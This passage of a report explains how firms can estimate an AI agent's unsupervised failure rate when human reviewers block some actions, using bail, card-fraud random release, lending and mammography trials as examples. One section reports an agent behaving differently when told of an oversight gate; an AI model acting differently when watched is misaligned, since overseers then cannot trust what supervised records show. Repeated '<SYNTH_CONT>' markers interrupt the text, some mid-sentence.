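Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same arithmetic to set a cautious rule for partial automation. The algorithm takes over a class of cases only if it would do better than the judge even if every unknown outcome counted against it. In Dane County, the rule automated only cases with relatively high ratings for both missing court and new crime, along with a violence warning. The gain was tiny, a 0.4-point reduction in error in the worst case.

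### An agent's approval log

An approval log has the same structure, except that the agent in effect recommends "allow" for every action it proposes. Suppose it proposes 1,000 actions. A reviewer rejects 70 and approves 930, and 14 of the approved actions fail. The monitoring system shows a failure rate of 1.5% of approved actions.

If the agent had acted alone on the same cases, the 14 failures would still have happened, and the 70 rejected actions would have added between 0 and 70 more. The agent's own failure rate is therefore between 14 and 84 in 1,000, or 1.4% to 8.4%. This range is 7 percentage points wide, which equals the share of actions rejected. The factor of 1 + l does not apply here because the calculation concerns only the agent's failures. Allowing for chance at each end, as the Dane County analysis did, widens the range to roughly 0.8% to 9.8%.

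The factor matters again when the firm decides whether to drop approval, because the reviewer's mistakes then count too. Suppose that blocking a good action is a tenth as harmful as letting a bad one through, so l is 0.1. Ignoring the reviewer's time, removing the reviewer is then better only if fewer than one in 11 of the rejected actions were bad, or six or fewer of the 70. The firm therefore needs some evidence of how many rejected actions were bad before it can decide.

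One way to get a single number is to assume that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) sets out the condition this requires, which is that among cases with the same recorded attributes, knowing whether the outcome was observed must not help predict it. If the only recorded attribute were the agent's name, this assumption would give the 70 rejected actions the same 1.5% failure rate as the rest, adding about one failure. It would treat the reviewer's rejections as random. More detailed records help, but a reviewer who reads the customer's message usually reacts to something the database doesn't record.

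Without that assumption, Liu and colleagues can identify only a range. They focus on comparing algorithms for accuracy and fairness together, but they also warn that a figure computed from observed outcomes alone may overstate accuracy where it matters most. The warning is meant for companies that must show an appropriate level of accuracy under the European Union's AI Act. For an agent, it would be more honest to report "1.4% to 8.4%" in the technical file, along with the number of rejections.

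The firm can narrow the range by using a second reviewer. Suppose it assigns another 1,000 proposals at random to a more lenient colleague, who approves 970, of which 29 fail. The agent alone would then fail in 2.9% to 5.9% of cases. If the lenient reviewer approves everything the strict one would, the 40 extra approvals brought 15 extra failures, so most of the strict reviewer's additional rejections blocked good actions. Contraction can then test whether an automated checker that rejected 40 of the lenient reviewer's 970 approvals would let through fewer failures than the strict reviewer did. It can't show how often the agent would fail with no checks, because no reviewer approved everything.

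Rejected proposals are also easier to judge than jailed defendants, because someone can often tell whether a proposal was wrong without carrying it out. A £400 refund on a £40 order is a mistake whether or not the shop sends it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests filling in missing outcomes where experts decide consistently. Suppose several people independently review the 70 rejections and all agree that 40 were bad and 15 were good, but split over the other 15. If their unanimous verdicts are correct, the agent's failure rate is between 5.4% and 6.9%. The method works if the reviewers agree because they know the job, but as with Utah's doctors, they may agree because they are all missing the same fact. Letting a few randomly chosen rejected actions proceed would provide real outcomes in place of such verdicts.

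### Where agents differ from bail

A judge either requires cash bail or doesn't, but a reviewer can also edit a proposal before approving it. The recorded outcome is then that of the edited version. Suppose the reviewer had edited 100 of the 930 approved actions, including two of the 14 that failed. The firm would know how the agent's own version turned out in only 830 cases, with 12 failures. The outcomes of the other 170 would be unknown, so the agent's failure rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 18.2%. A firm that records edits as plain approvals would still calculate a range of 1.4% to 8.4%.

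The range is even wider when tasks have many steps. Suppose the 1,000 proposals came from 100 tasks of ten steps each, and the 70 rejections, only 7% of the steps, fell in 50 of those tasks. After a rejection the agent tries something else, so the remaining steps might never have arisen without the reviewer. Only the 50 tasks without a rejection show unaided work from start to finish. If six of these ended badly, the agent alone would fail between 6 and 56 of the 100 tasks, because its unaided result on the other 50 is unknown.

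If an agent finished a task without interruption, the log shows the state of the work at every earlier point, so an analyst can still estimate the effect of stopping it sooner. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to agents, replays logs in this way. If the agent really was stopped, the method can't recover what would have happened had it continued. Where the logs contain no comparable cases, it too produces a range rather than a single figure.

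The same study found that telling an agent about oversight can change its behaviour. When the agent's instructions announced an oversight gate, it abandoned tasks more often than the researchers had predicted from logs of unannounced runs. Results with an unannounced gate were compatible with the prediction. The Dane County comparison was protected from this effect because the arrestees didn't know whether the judge had the score. During an approval stage, an agent's instructions often say that a person will check its work. Removing that sentence at promotion may change what the agent proposes. If it does, even the 930 approved actions may not show what it will do unsupervised.

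Cases can also affect one another. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests, partly to make it more plausible that the cases did not influence one another. In an approval stage, this influence is often intended. For example, a reviewer rejects a bad refund, someone corrects the agent's instructions, and the next 50 proposals are better. The later entries in the log then come from a version of the agent that would not exist without the reviewer.

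The range of 1.4% to 8.4% applies only to the same 1,000 cases. Promoting the agent can change who sends requests and what they ask for, as a lender's customers may change their applications once they learn what gets approved. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study a model that its owner repeatedly retrains only on the cases it accepted. They prove that this retraining can push the model as far from the right one as its settings allow, even if the population never changes. Their remedy keeps the rejected cases in the calculation and assumes the worst plausible outcome for each. In lending simulations, this came close to the results of retraining with every outcome known.

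A firm that improves its agent using only approved actions takes the same risk, which it can reduce by keeping the rejected actions too. If promoting the agent only changes the mix of familiar requests, the firm can also reweight the log to match the new mix. Reweighting won't work if promotion brings in kinds of requests that always went to senior staff.

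## Card payments: letting a random few through to learn the true error rate

Payment firms can let through a small random share of the payments they would otherwise block, then wait to see which turn out to be fraud. A court would struggle to justify releasing defendants this way, but a wrongly approved payment usually loses someone money rather than putting them in danger. An organisation can likewise allow a small random share of the actions its reviewers reject and observe the results. Unlike the ranges in the bail analysis, the estimates from this method, called random release, become more precise as cases accumulate.

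Card fraud takes weeks to come to light. A thief uses a stolen card number to order a television from an online shop, then sells it. Eventually the cardholder notices the charge and disputes it, and the shop loses the money. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, gives every payment a risk score and blocks those that score too high. Cardholders can't dispute a blocked payment, so fraud detection also has the selective labels problem, as *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out.

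### How Stripe's second model got worse

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Michael Manapat of Stripe described a company that ignores the problem. The company trains a model on nine months of payments, tests it on the tenth month and leaves out the last two months because disputes over those payments are still coming in. The tests go well, so it starts blocking every payment that scores above 50. A year later, it trains and tests a new model the same way on new data, and the new model performs much worse.

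Manapat didn't think fraudsters' changing tactics explained such a large drop. The first model had blocked the fraud it could recognise, so the second had few examples of it to learn from. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk about Stripe's system, Leela Senthil Nathan warned that new models would "forget" how to detect such fraud. Stripe also couldn't judge a change of policy. If a shop complained about losing good customers and asked for a threshold of 70, Stripe couldn't tell how many of the payments scoring between 50 and 70 were fraud.

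The simplest remedy was to let through 5% of the payments that the model wanted to block. Manapat illustrated it with invented figures for a million payments:

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Allowed through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraud among those allowed | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Each one counts as | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated fraud in total | 10,000 | 80,000 |

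By this estimate, 80% of payments above the threshold are fraud, and the model identifies 80,000 of the 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Without the 5% release, the firm would have seen only the 10,000 frauds the model missed.

### Counting each outcome 1/p times

The calculation in the table is an example of inverse-probability weighting. If a payment had probability p of going through, its outcome counts 1/p times. Take a payment above the threshold that would turn out to be fraud. With probability p it goes ahead and adds 1/p to the count, and otherwise it adds nothing. On average it adds

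p × (1/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = 1

which is what one fraud should add. This holds for any p above zero, and p can differ from payment to payment as long as the firm records it.

If p is zero for some kind of case, the firm never sees outcomes for that kind, and weighting can't correct for the gap. A firm could release thousands of small refunds and still not know how often large ones fail. It can only give a range for the overall failure rate, from the value if none of the missing cases would fail to the value if all of them would. If 40 of 10,000 proposals had no chance of release, that range is 0.4 percentage points wide before any allowance for chance.

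The probability of letting a payment through can be lower for riskier payments, and Stripe replaced its flat 5% with one that fell as the fraud score rose. A payment that scores 51 could easily be legitimate, so its outcome is informative. One that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud, and Stripe might release only one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 of those. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) similarly recommends exploring where the expected cost is low or the model is uncertain. Manapat imagined a risk team with a budget of $10,000 a month for deliberate fraud losses, most of which would go to payments near the threshold if the probability fell with the score.

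Suppose an action is released with probability p, fails with probability q, and costs L if it fails. It then adds about q/p to the variance of the estimated number of failures, and p × q × L to the expected loss. For a fixed total expected loss, the variance is smallest when p is proportional to 1/√L, so an action whose failure would cost a hundred times as much should be released a tenth as often.

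Very small release probabilities make the estimate unstable, however. A payment released with a probability of one in 10,000 counted 10,000 times, so when Stripe plotted its model's performance over a rolling 90 days, the estimate jumped when that one payment entered the window and again when it left.

The firm can also use the same log to test policies it has never used. In one of Manapat's examples, the released payments with scores above 50 were a fraud with weight 5 and a legitimate payment with weight 4, so only 5/9 of the blocked payments were fraud. Raising the threshold to 62 would have let the legitimate payment through and still stopped the fraud. With a realistic number of cases, a firm could test a new automated checker for an agent in the same way.

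Stripe has since published two figures for the share of legitimate payments it blocks by mistake. *How we built it*, an engineer's account of the fraud system, gives 0.1%, and *Optimizing payments at scale*, a 2026 guide, gives less than 0.05%. Neither explains how Stripe arrived at its figure, which requires estimating how blocked payments would have turned out. The engineer also puts fraud at roughly one payment in 1,000. At a 0.1% error rate, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds and 1,000 mistaken blocks, so even if the system caught every fraud, about half the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

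### Two lenders that approved people at random

Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, studied a South African lender whose senior managers thought branch staff were too strict. Over two months in 2004, loan officers sorted new applicants into approvals, marginal rejections and clear rejections. Software then randomly chose some of the 787 marginal rejections for the officers to approve, with a probability of 0.5 for applicants with better credit scores and 0.25 for the rest.

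Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the resulting loans in full, compared with 76.4% of the loans that officers had approved normally. The marginal loans still made an estimated profit of about $32 each. The officers could tell better applicants from worse ones to some extent, but they were turning away profitable business.

That result doesn't extend to the 705 clear rejections, which had no chance of approval. It may also make the marginal group look more creditworthy than it was. Branch managers, whose pay depended partly on how loans performed, followed only 53% of the software's instructions to approve, and they may have picked the applicants most likely to repay.

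In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues used 1,967 loans that Monedo, an online lender, had approved at random. Of these, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved normally. Monedo's screening was therefore removing a lot of risk that its ordinary records didn't show.

The random sample also let the researchers check cheaper evaluation methods. Testing a scoring model only on accepted customers misjudged its accuracy by about 0.12, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reweighting the accepted customers to look more like all applicants was no better, at 0.13, and still missed the kinds of applicant Monedo had never accepted. Including the rejected applicants and estimating their likely outcomes cut the error to about 0.01. Once a random sample has confirmed that such a method works, a firm may be able to release fewer cases in future.

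### Ten thousand proposals

For an agent, the reviewer takes the place of the fraud score. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals. Reviewers approve 9,700, of which 100 fail, and reject 300. The approved actions have a failure rate of about 1%, but it is unknown how many of the rejected ones would have failed, so the agent's own rate is somewhere between 1% and 4%.

Now the firm releases each rejected action with probability 0.1. About 30 go ahead, and nine of them fail. Each of the nine counts ten times, so together they stand for 90 failures among the 300 rejections. The estimate for the agent alone is

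(100 + 9 × 10) / 10,000 = 190 / 10,000 = 1.9%

The margin of error depends mostly on the nine released failures. A failure that counts once adds about 1 to the variance of the total, and a failure that counts ten times adds about 10², or 100. The variance is therefore about 100 + 900 = 1,000, and the standard error is its square root, about 32. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 128 to 252 failures, or roughly 1.3% to 2.5%. This interval is approximate because there are so few released failures, and a more exact one would reach somewhat higher.

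The agent alone would fail nearly twice as often as the approved record suggests. The reviewers are also blocking many good actions, since 21 of the 30 released actions succeeded. Whether the firm should drop review depends on whether preventing about 90 failures is worth blocking about 210 good actions and using the reviewers' time.

A more precise estimate requires letting more failures through. To halve the width of the interval, the firm needs about four times as many proposals, which would mean 36 released failures instead of nine. It could instead raise the release probability to 0.5 and get an interval of about 1.6% to 2.2% from the original 10,000 proposals, but 45 rejected actions would go through and fail. Keeping the probability at 0.1 for five times as long would give similar precision with the same 45 failures, so a higher probability mainly saves time.

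### Releasing one action or a whole case

In the example, the firm releases single actions while reviewers check everything else. This works well for one-step tasks, but it misses part of what happens when an agent works alone. Suppose the firm releases an action that sends a refund to the wrong account. The agent then proposes to close the customer's complaint, but a reviewer sees that the customer hasn't been paid and rejects the closure. The log contains one failure, which a colleague soon fixes. Without any review, the complaint would have been closed, and the customer might have disputed the original charge six weeks later.

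In an unsupervised holdout, the firm picks some cases at random as they arrive and lets the agent handle them from beginning to end without approval. It then follows them for a fixed period, long enough for late costs to appear. For card payments, Manapat allowed 60 days. If the firm picks the cases before its rules send the hard ones to senior staff, the holdout can include those too. The firm can also remove any mention of a reviewer from the agent's instructions, as it would when promoting the agent to unsupervised work.

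Manapat reached a similar conclusion about payments. He recommended allowing or blocking the whole payment session, because a fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times in a row, and those attempts aren't independent. Of the two lenders, the South African one lent to some applicants it would otherwise have rejected, while Monedo gave its customers loans without any scoring, according to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019).

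The holdout causes more harm for the same precision. If the agent's true failure rate is 1.9% and each case involves one proposal, about 2,000 unreviewed cases give an interval of 1.3% to 2.5%. Around 38 of them would fail, including 18 that reviewers would have prevented. Releasing single rejected actions would lead to nine preventable failures. The holdout's extra harm is worth accepting if tasks have many steps or if the damage tends to appear late. For a one-step refund whose result is visible the next day, releasing single rejected actions is better.

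Staff can distort the results of either design by repairing errors in holdout cases. The firm should still count those errors and log how long each repair took. A small holdout also can't show what would happen if customers or fraudsters learned that nobody was checking any more.

### Recording the verdict, and deciding when to stop

When the firm lets individual rejected actions through at random, the reviewer has to record a verdict before the software makes the random choice. The South African loan officers did this, and Stripe's log kept the original decision to block alongside what the system actually did. A reviewer who saw the random choice first might stop reading actions that were going ahead anyway, and the firm then couldn't tell which of them the reviewer would have rejected.

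Reviewers also must not be able to overrule the random draw without a record. Suppose they stop 14 of the 30 releases, including seven of the nine that would have failed. The log would then contain only two failures, which would count as 20 in the estimate, and the estimated error rate would fall from 1.9% to 1.2%. If reviewers need an emergency veto, the firm should record every use of it and treat the outcome as missing.

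Checking the results every week and promoting the agent as soon as they look good also causes errors, because each check gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, spreads the permitted risk of a wrong decision over all the checks. If the total is 5%, the first check gets about 3% (5% × 6/π²), the second gets a quarter of that amount, the third a ninth, and so on. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the total never exceeds 5%. Deng divides each portion further when testing several actions or thresholds at once.

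The number of cases the firm needs depends on how many times it has looked at the results. Suppose it will promote an agent only if the evidence puts its failure rate at or below 2%. With a single look, 149 unreviewed cases without a failure are enough, in line with the rule of three. On a third look, the firm needs 282 cases if none fail, and more if any do.

Evidence also goes out of date. Deng proves that past outcomes can't guarantee the current error rate unless the firm assumes some bound on how fast that rate can change. The framework therefore adds an allowance for the age of the evidence to its error estimate, and sends actions back to review when the total exceeds the error limit. Deng tested this on historical online payments with simulated random checks. The system could automate 84% of payments with no allowance, but only 5% when the error rate was allowed to rise each day by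 2.5% of the limit. An agent can change faster than that if its supplier replaces the underlying model, so the firm should start collecting evidence afresh for each new model.

Reviewers should keep checking a random sample of the agent's decisions after promotion. Checking more decisions can reduce the total review work. In Deng's test, people reviewed 27% of payments when the random checks covered 5% of the automated ones, but only 23% when the checks covered 10%, because the extra evidence let the system automate more. When the checks covered 30%, they added enough reviews to raise the total to 38%.

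The firm also needs a rule for stopping the trial if it causes too much harm, such as after a fixed total loss or any single failure above a certain severity. If the trial stops this way, the firm should not promote the agent for now. It also should not treat the trial's failure rate as the true rate, because a trial that ends on a bad run tends to overstate it.

Caps on loss can conflict with the need to give every kind of case some chance of release. If the firm refuses to release any refund above £500, p is zero for those refunds, and the firm has to report a range for them. A monthly budget can create the same gap. If it runs out on the 20th, later cases that month have no chance of release, and fraud may differ late in the month. The firm would do better to set lower probabilities from the start. If it has to change them, it should log the new values so that each outcome still gets the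 right weight.

### Releasing an action that someone believes is harmful

Random release is ethically problematic because the firm collects data by carrying out actions that a reviewer has warned will hurt a particular customer. That customer is harmed for the benefit of the firm and its later customers. In the example, nine actions went wrong after a reviewer had tried to stop them.

One response is that blocking does harm too. The ethics statement in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of payment fraud, notes that a mistaken block hurts an honest buyer, while a missed fraud hurts sellers and the platform. The South African experiment offers better evidence, because Karlan and Zinman followed up the applicants six to twelve months later. Those the software had selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely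 to have a job than those it had left rejected, and 5.8 points less likely to report hunger at home. The approved group also reported somewhat more stress, and their loans carried 200% annual interest. On balance, rejection seems to have hurt applicants, even though it was partly meant to protect them.

A firm that would otherwise drop review without knowing the agent's error rate has another reason to run the trial. Random release causes about nine extra failures in 10,000 proposals, whereas dropping review would cause about 90 in every 10,000 from then on. But this justifies the trial only if a bad result would stop the firm from dropping review. It also doesn't justify releasing an action that could kill someone, such as renewing a prescription after a doctor has refused to. For those actions, the firm should keep review and accept that it won't learn the agent's exact failure rate.

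Limiting releases to reversible actions removes much of the objection, since a firm can usually correct a wrong address or cancel a duplicate booking. But the results apply only to those actions, and a good record on address changes is weak evidence of how the agent would handle payments. Some actions are also harder to reverse than they look. Stripe can refund or reverse a charge if the same card turns up in a confirmed fraud elsewhere, but the shop may already have shipped the goods. If the firm does reverse a released action, it should count that as a probable failure, or the reversals will make the agent look safer than it is.

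Delaying an action gives people time to cancel it, but only helps if the error shows up before the delay ends. Stripe briefly delays the final processing of charges that are likely to be refunded, because cancelling a charge is cheaper than refunding it later. Nearly a quarter of refunds occur within the first 48 hours, but the rest come later, and fraud disputes can take weeks or months. A two-day delay on an agent's refunds would catch an error that a customer reports the next morning, but would miss one she finds on her statement at the end of the month.

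The firm can avoid real harm by carrying out all 300 rejected actions in a realistic copy of the system and checking whether they delete the wrong records or pay the wrong amount. This is the best option when the damage would appear inside the software. It doesn't work for card fraud, because whether a charge is fraudulent depends on who is holding the card, and the copy doesn't contain that information. It is also a weak test of how real customers would react to a rude or misleading message, because simulated customers behave as their designers expect.

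Asking for consent is the most direct answer to the objection. The South African applicants couldn't give it, because neither they nor the comparison group knew that chance had played a part in the decision. Telling them might have changed who applied or how they repaid, but an organisation can often ask for consent in general terms without revealing which cases it has selected at random. The results may then apply mainly to the kind of people who volunteer, as in Utah's pilot.

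A payment firm could ask shops to take part and promise to cover their losses. That seems the least it should do if it lets through charges it expects to be fraudulent. Asking the cardholder is harder because, when the payment arrives, the firm doesn't know whether the person at the checkout is the cardholder or a thief.

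## Medical scans: software tested alone and beside a doctor

Medical imaging offers unusually good evidence of how software performs without help, because a hospital can run new software on thousands of old scans whose diagnosis it already knows. This puts no patient at risk, and the software can attempt every case, including those that would normally go to a senior specialist. A payment firm, by contrast, has to let a blocked charge through to learn whether it was fraud. But many of the best-known imaging studies measure the software and the doctor together.

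### Two kinds of test

In a standalone test, researchers run the software on scans and compare its output with a reference diagnosis, such as a biopsy result or two years of follow-up without disease. They report its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. In a reader study, several doctors read the same scans with and without the software, and the researchers measure how much their accuracy changes. This shows aided performance, which is how well a person does with the software's output.

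Suppose doctors working alone find 80 of 100 cancers, and two software products each mark ten of the 20 that the doctors miss. The doctors accept every correct mark and still report every cancer they had already found.

| Cancers, out of 100 | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors find unaided | 80 | 80 |
| Software also marks, among those 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Software marks, among the 20 doctors miss | 10 | 10 |
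| Doctors find with the software | 90 | 90 |
| Software finds alone | 60 | 90 |

The products get the same aided score, but product A would miss 40 cancers if it worked alone. Its aided score depends only on the ten cancers it adds. Doctors can also dismiss false marks, so a product that raised far too many alarms to work alone could still do well in a reader study.

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covered 2,041 cancers. At one threshold, the software alone found 58.7% of them, fewer than the 63.7% the first radiologist found. When a simulation combined the same software with human reading, the share found rose to 74.6%, about the same as the 73.9% the human readers found together.

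Ramli Hamid, Ab Mumin and colleagues (2025) ran a small reader study in Malaysia, reported in *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*. Four doctors read 434 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) without software, then read them again with it after a six-week gap to let them forget the cases. Average sensitivity rose from 89.2% to 90.0% and specificity from 57.2% to 62.2%. Ramli Hamid and colleagues call the improvement significant, but their table gives p-values of 0.14 and 0.195, so chance could easily explain both changes. About one in six cases was cancer, compared with roughly one in 200 in ordinary screening. Doctors may also read differently when they know they are in a study and no patient is waiting for the result.

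The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires different evidence depending on what the software does. Makers of medical image analyzers, which mark possible findings for a doctor, must show that the product improves doctors' performance and must describe how it performs alone. Makers of software that only moves urgent scans up a doctor's worklist must show that the sorting works, for example that doctors reach those scans sooner. Makers of software that diagnoses eye disease from retinal photographs must provide the software's own sensitivity and specificity under the conditions in which clinics will use it. FDA clearance as a reading aid is therefore not evidence that a product can replace the doctor who reads the scan.

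Even as a reading aid, software that does well in tests can disappoint in everyday practice. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection product for mammograms in 1998, after tests on past scans, and such products spread widely in American clinics. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they produced many false marks and failed to improve accuracy in a large study of everyday practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) later compared about 626,000 American mammograms read with or without the software. Among radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. The scans were not assigned at random, so the software may not have caused the whole difference, but there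 was no sign of the expected benefit. Modern products learn directly from images and are much more accurate. Researchers have also tested them in live screening programmes, where the results include the effect of doctors' reactions to the software.

### MASAI: the software sorts, and radiologists read

In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could decide which scans needed the second reader. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI group, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the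 score, and for higher-risk scans they could also display the software's marks on suspicious areas.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
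| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last three rows come from the trial's final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Finding more cancers at screening may partly mean finding harmless ones, so cancers that appear between screenings are an important check. The AI group had 12% fewer of these, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. This met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading.

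This is strong evidence for removing the second radiologist from most scans. We can learn little from it about removing the first, because a radiologist still read every scan and made every recall decision. The software gave its highest warning to 655 women. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9%. If radiologists had recalled every woman with a score of 10, the AI group would have had at least 3,800 recalls instead of 1,110.

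*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German study, gives some idea of how this software would do alone. It used a version that the manufacturer says has the same algorithm as the one in MASAI. Two radiologists read each of 15,356 mammograms without seeing the software's result. The software flagged 102 of the 115 cancers (88.7%) when a score of 10 counted as positive, compared with 76.5% for the average single radiologist and 91.3% for two. But it flagged 1,223 women in total, so a radiologist had to rule out 11 false alarms for each cancer it found. All three percentages are too high, because the 115 include only cancers that the software or a radiologist had spotted.

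Extra recalls create work that a count of readings doesn't include. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated that using software in place of one of the two radiologists who read each scan in Norway would save about 3.3 working years of radiologists' time annually. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take about 4.6 working years, more than the software would save. Recalls rose only slightly in MASAI, but radiologists were there to limit them.

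### ScreenTrustCAD and shadow runs

In the other large Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists gave their first verdicts without seeing the AI's result. Two radiologists and the AI each assessed 55,581 mammograms independently (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*), so the researchers could compare the AI's judgement with the doctors' on the same women. In Utah's prescription pilot, by contrast, doctors reviewed a recommendation the AI had already made.

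If the AI or either of the two first readers flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. At this stage they could see all the information, including the AI's score. The AI's flags led to 246 cancer diagnoses and the two first readers' flags led to 250, so on this measure the AI alone did about as well as those two radiologists together. The AI's flags also led to 47% fewer recalls than theirs.

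But "AI alone" here means that the AI did the first reading alone. The radiologists in the discussion dismissed 2,301 of the 3,162 scans it flagged. The published totals also reveal how differently they treated its flags:

| Who flagged the scan | Scans | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,898 | 87 (5%) | 19 |
| One or both radiologists only | 2,840 | 855 (30%) | 23 |
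| AI and at least one radiologist | 1,264 | 774 (61%) | 227 |

When only the AI had flagged a scan, the radiologists recalled one woman in 20, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. When only a colleague had flagged it, they recalled nearly one in three, and 3% of those had cancer. They seem to have wanted much stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman only the AI had flagged. Dembrower and colleagues think the radiologists were inclined to dismiss the AI's flags because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing, and that the trial therefore probably underestimated the AI. Many of the 1,811 dismissed flags were surely false alarms, but none of those women had a biopsy. Follow-up will show how many later developed cancer.

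ScreenTrustCAD was therefore only partly a shadow run, meaning a test in which people decide each case without seeing the system's decision and nobody acts on that decision. Its first stage fit the definition, but the AI's flags then affected patients' care. A full shadow run would have measured the AI more cleanly, but it would have meant ignoring the AI-only flags, including the 19 that turned out to be cancer.

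Google and several British hospitals tested breast cancer screening software on old scans and then on current ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* began with 115,973 old mammograms and 39 months of follow-up. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. According to ICT&Health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* (2026), it initially recalled more women than the human readers did. Those extra women would actually have been called back if the software had gone straight into use. The new scans differed from the old ones, and the researchers had to change the threshold.

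Such surprises are common enough that each site needs its own check. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 standalone studies and estimated that accuracy in a new setting could range from 0.73 to 0.96, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* points to the X-ray machine as one cause. Another is the software version. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one.

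A shadow run can also keep routing and filtering from affecting the record. If the people deciding can't see the system's answer, it can't influence them to agree.

How much a shadow run can show depends on whether the correct answer becomes known regardless of what anyone does. A tumour usually grows whether or not a doctor recalls the woman, so follow-up can eventually show that the software was right to flag her. But if the agent would have paid a refund and the shop didn't, the shop won't learn how the customer would have reacted. A shadow run is also weak for tasks with many steps. If the agent would have sent a different email from the employee's, the customer still replies to the employee's, and the agent's next decision starts from a conversation it would not have had. Nor can a shadow run show how staff or customers would behave once the system was in charge.

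### Software whose answer is final

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices any loss of sight, and many patients miss their regular eye checks. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects this damage in ordinary clinics without an eye doctor reading the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Staff at ten primary care sites photographed 900 patients, and a specialist reading centre used more detailed images to make the diagnoses against which the system was judged. The system flagged 173 of 198 patients who had more than mild disease (87%) and cleared 556 of 621 who did not (90%).

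The reading centre supplied a diagnosis for 852 patients, but the system gave a result for only 819 of them, because the other 33 patients' images weren't good enough. The trial left those 33 out of sensitivity and specificity and reported separately that the system could handle 96.1% of patients. If all 33 had the disease and the trial had counted them as misses, sensitivity would have been 173 out of 231, or 75%. That would be too harsh, since a clinic can retake the photograph or send the patient to an eye doctor. But somebody has to do that work, so reports of a standalone score should always include the share of cases in which the system gave no answer.

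Another kind of product reads chest X-rays, signs off those it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of this approach. The share of X-rays the software handled by itself ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% and averaged 42.3%.

That average is the plain mean of the 12 datasets in the review, though Vasilev and colleagues call it weighted. Weighting by the number of X-rays gives about 77%, because three studies supplied nearly all the X-rays. The lower end of the range is also doubtful. The 28.0% that the review lists for a Danish study by Plesner and colleagues is the share of *normal* X-rays the software cleared. It cleared 130 of all 1,529 X-rays, or 8.5%.

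None of these averages would help a hospital much, because the share depends heavily on who comes for an X-ray. Vasilev and colleagues calculated what software with their pooled accuracy (97.8% sensitivity and 94.8% specificity) would do with 10,000 X-rays at three different rates of disease:

| Abnormal X-rays in the sample | Cleared without a doctor | Abnormal ones among those cleared |
|---|---|---|
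| 0.2% | 9,461 | fewer than 1 |
| 45% | 5,313 | 99 (1.9%) |
| 85% | 1,609 | 187 (11.6%) |

The same software looks very useful in the first row but useless and dangerous in the last. Accuracy also varied with the type of patient. Pooled sensitivity was 99.9% and specificity 100% in studies of the general population, compared with 96.2% and 70% in studies of hospital patients.

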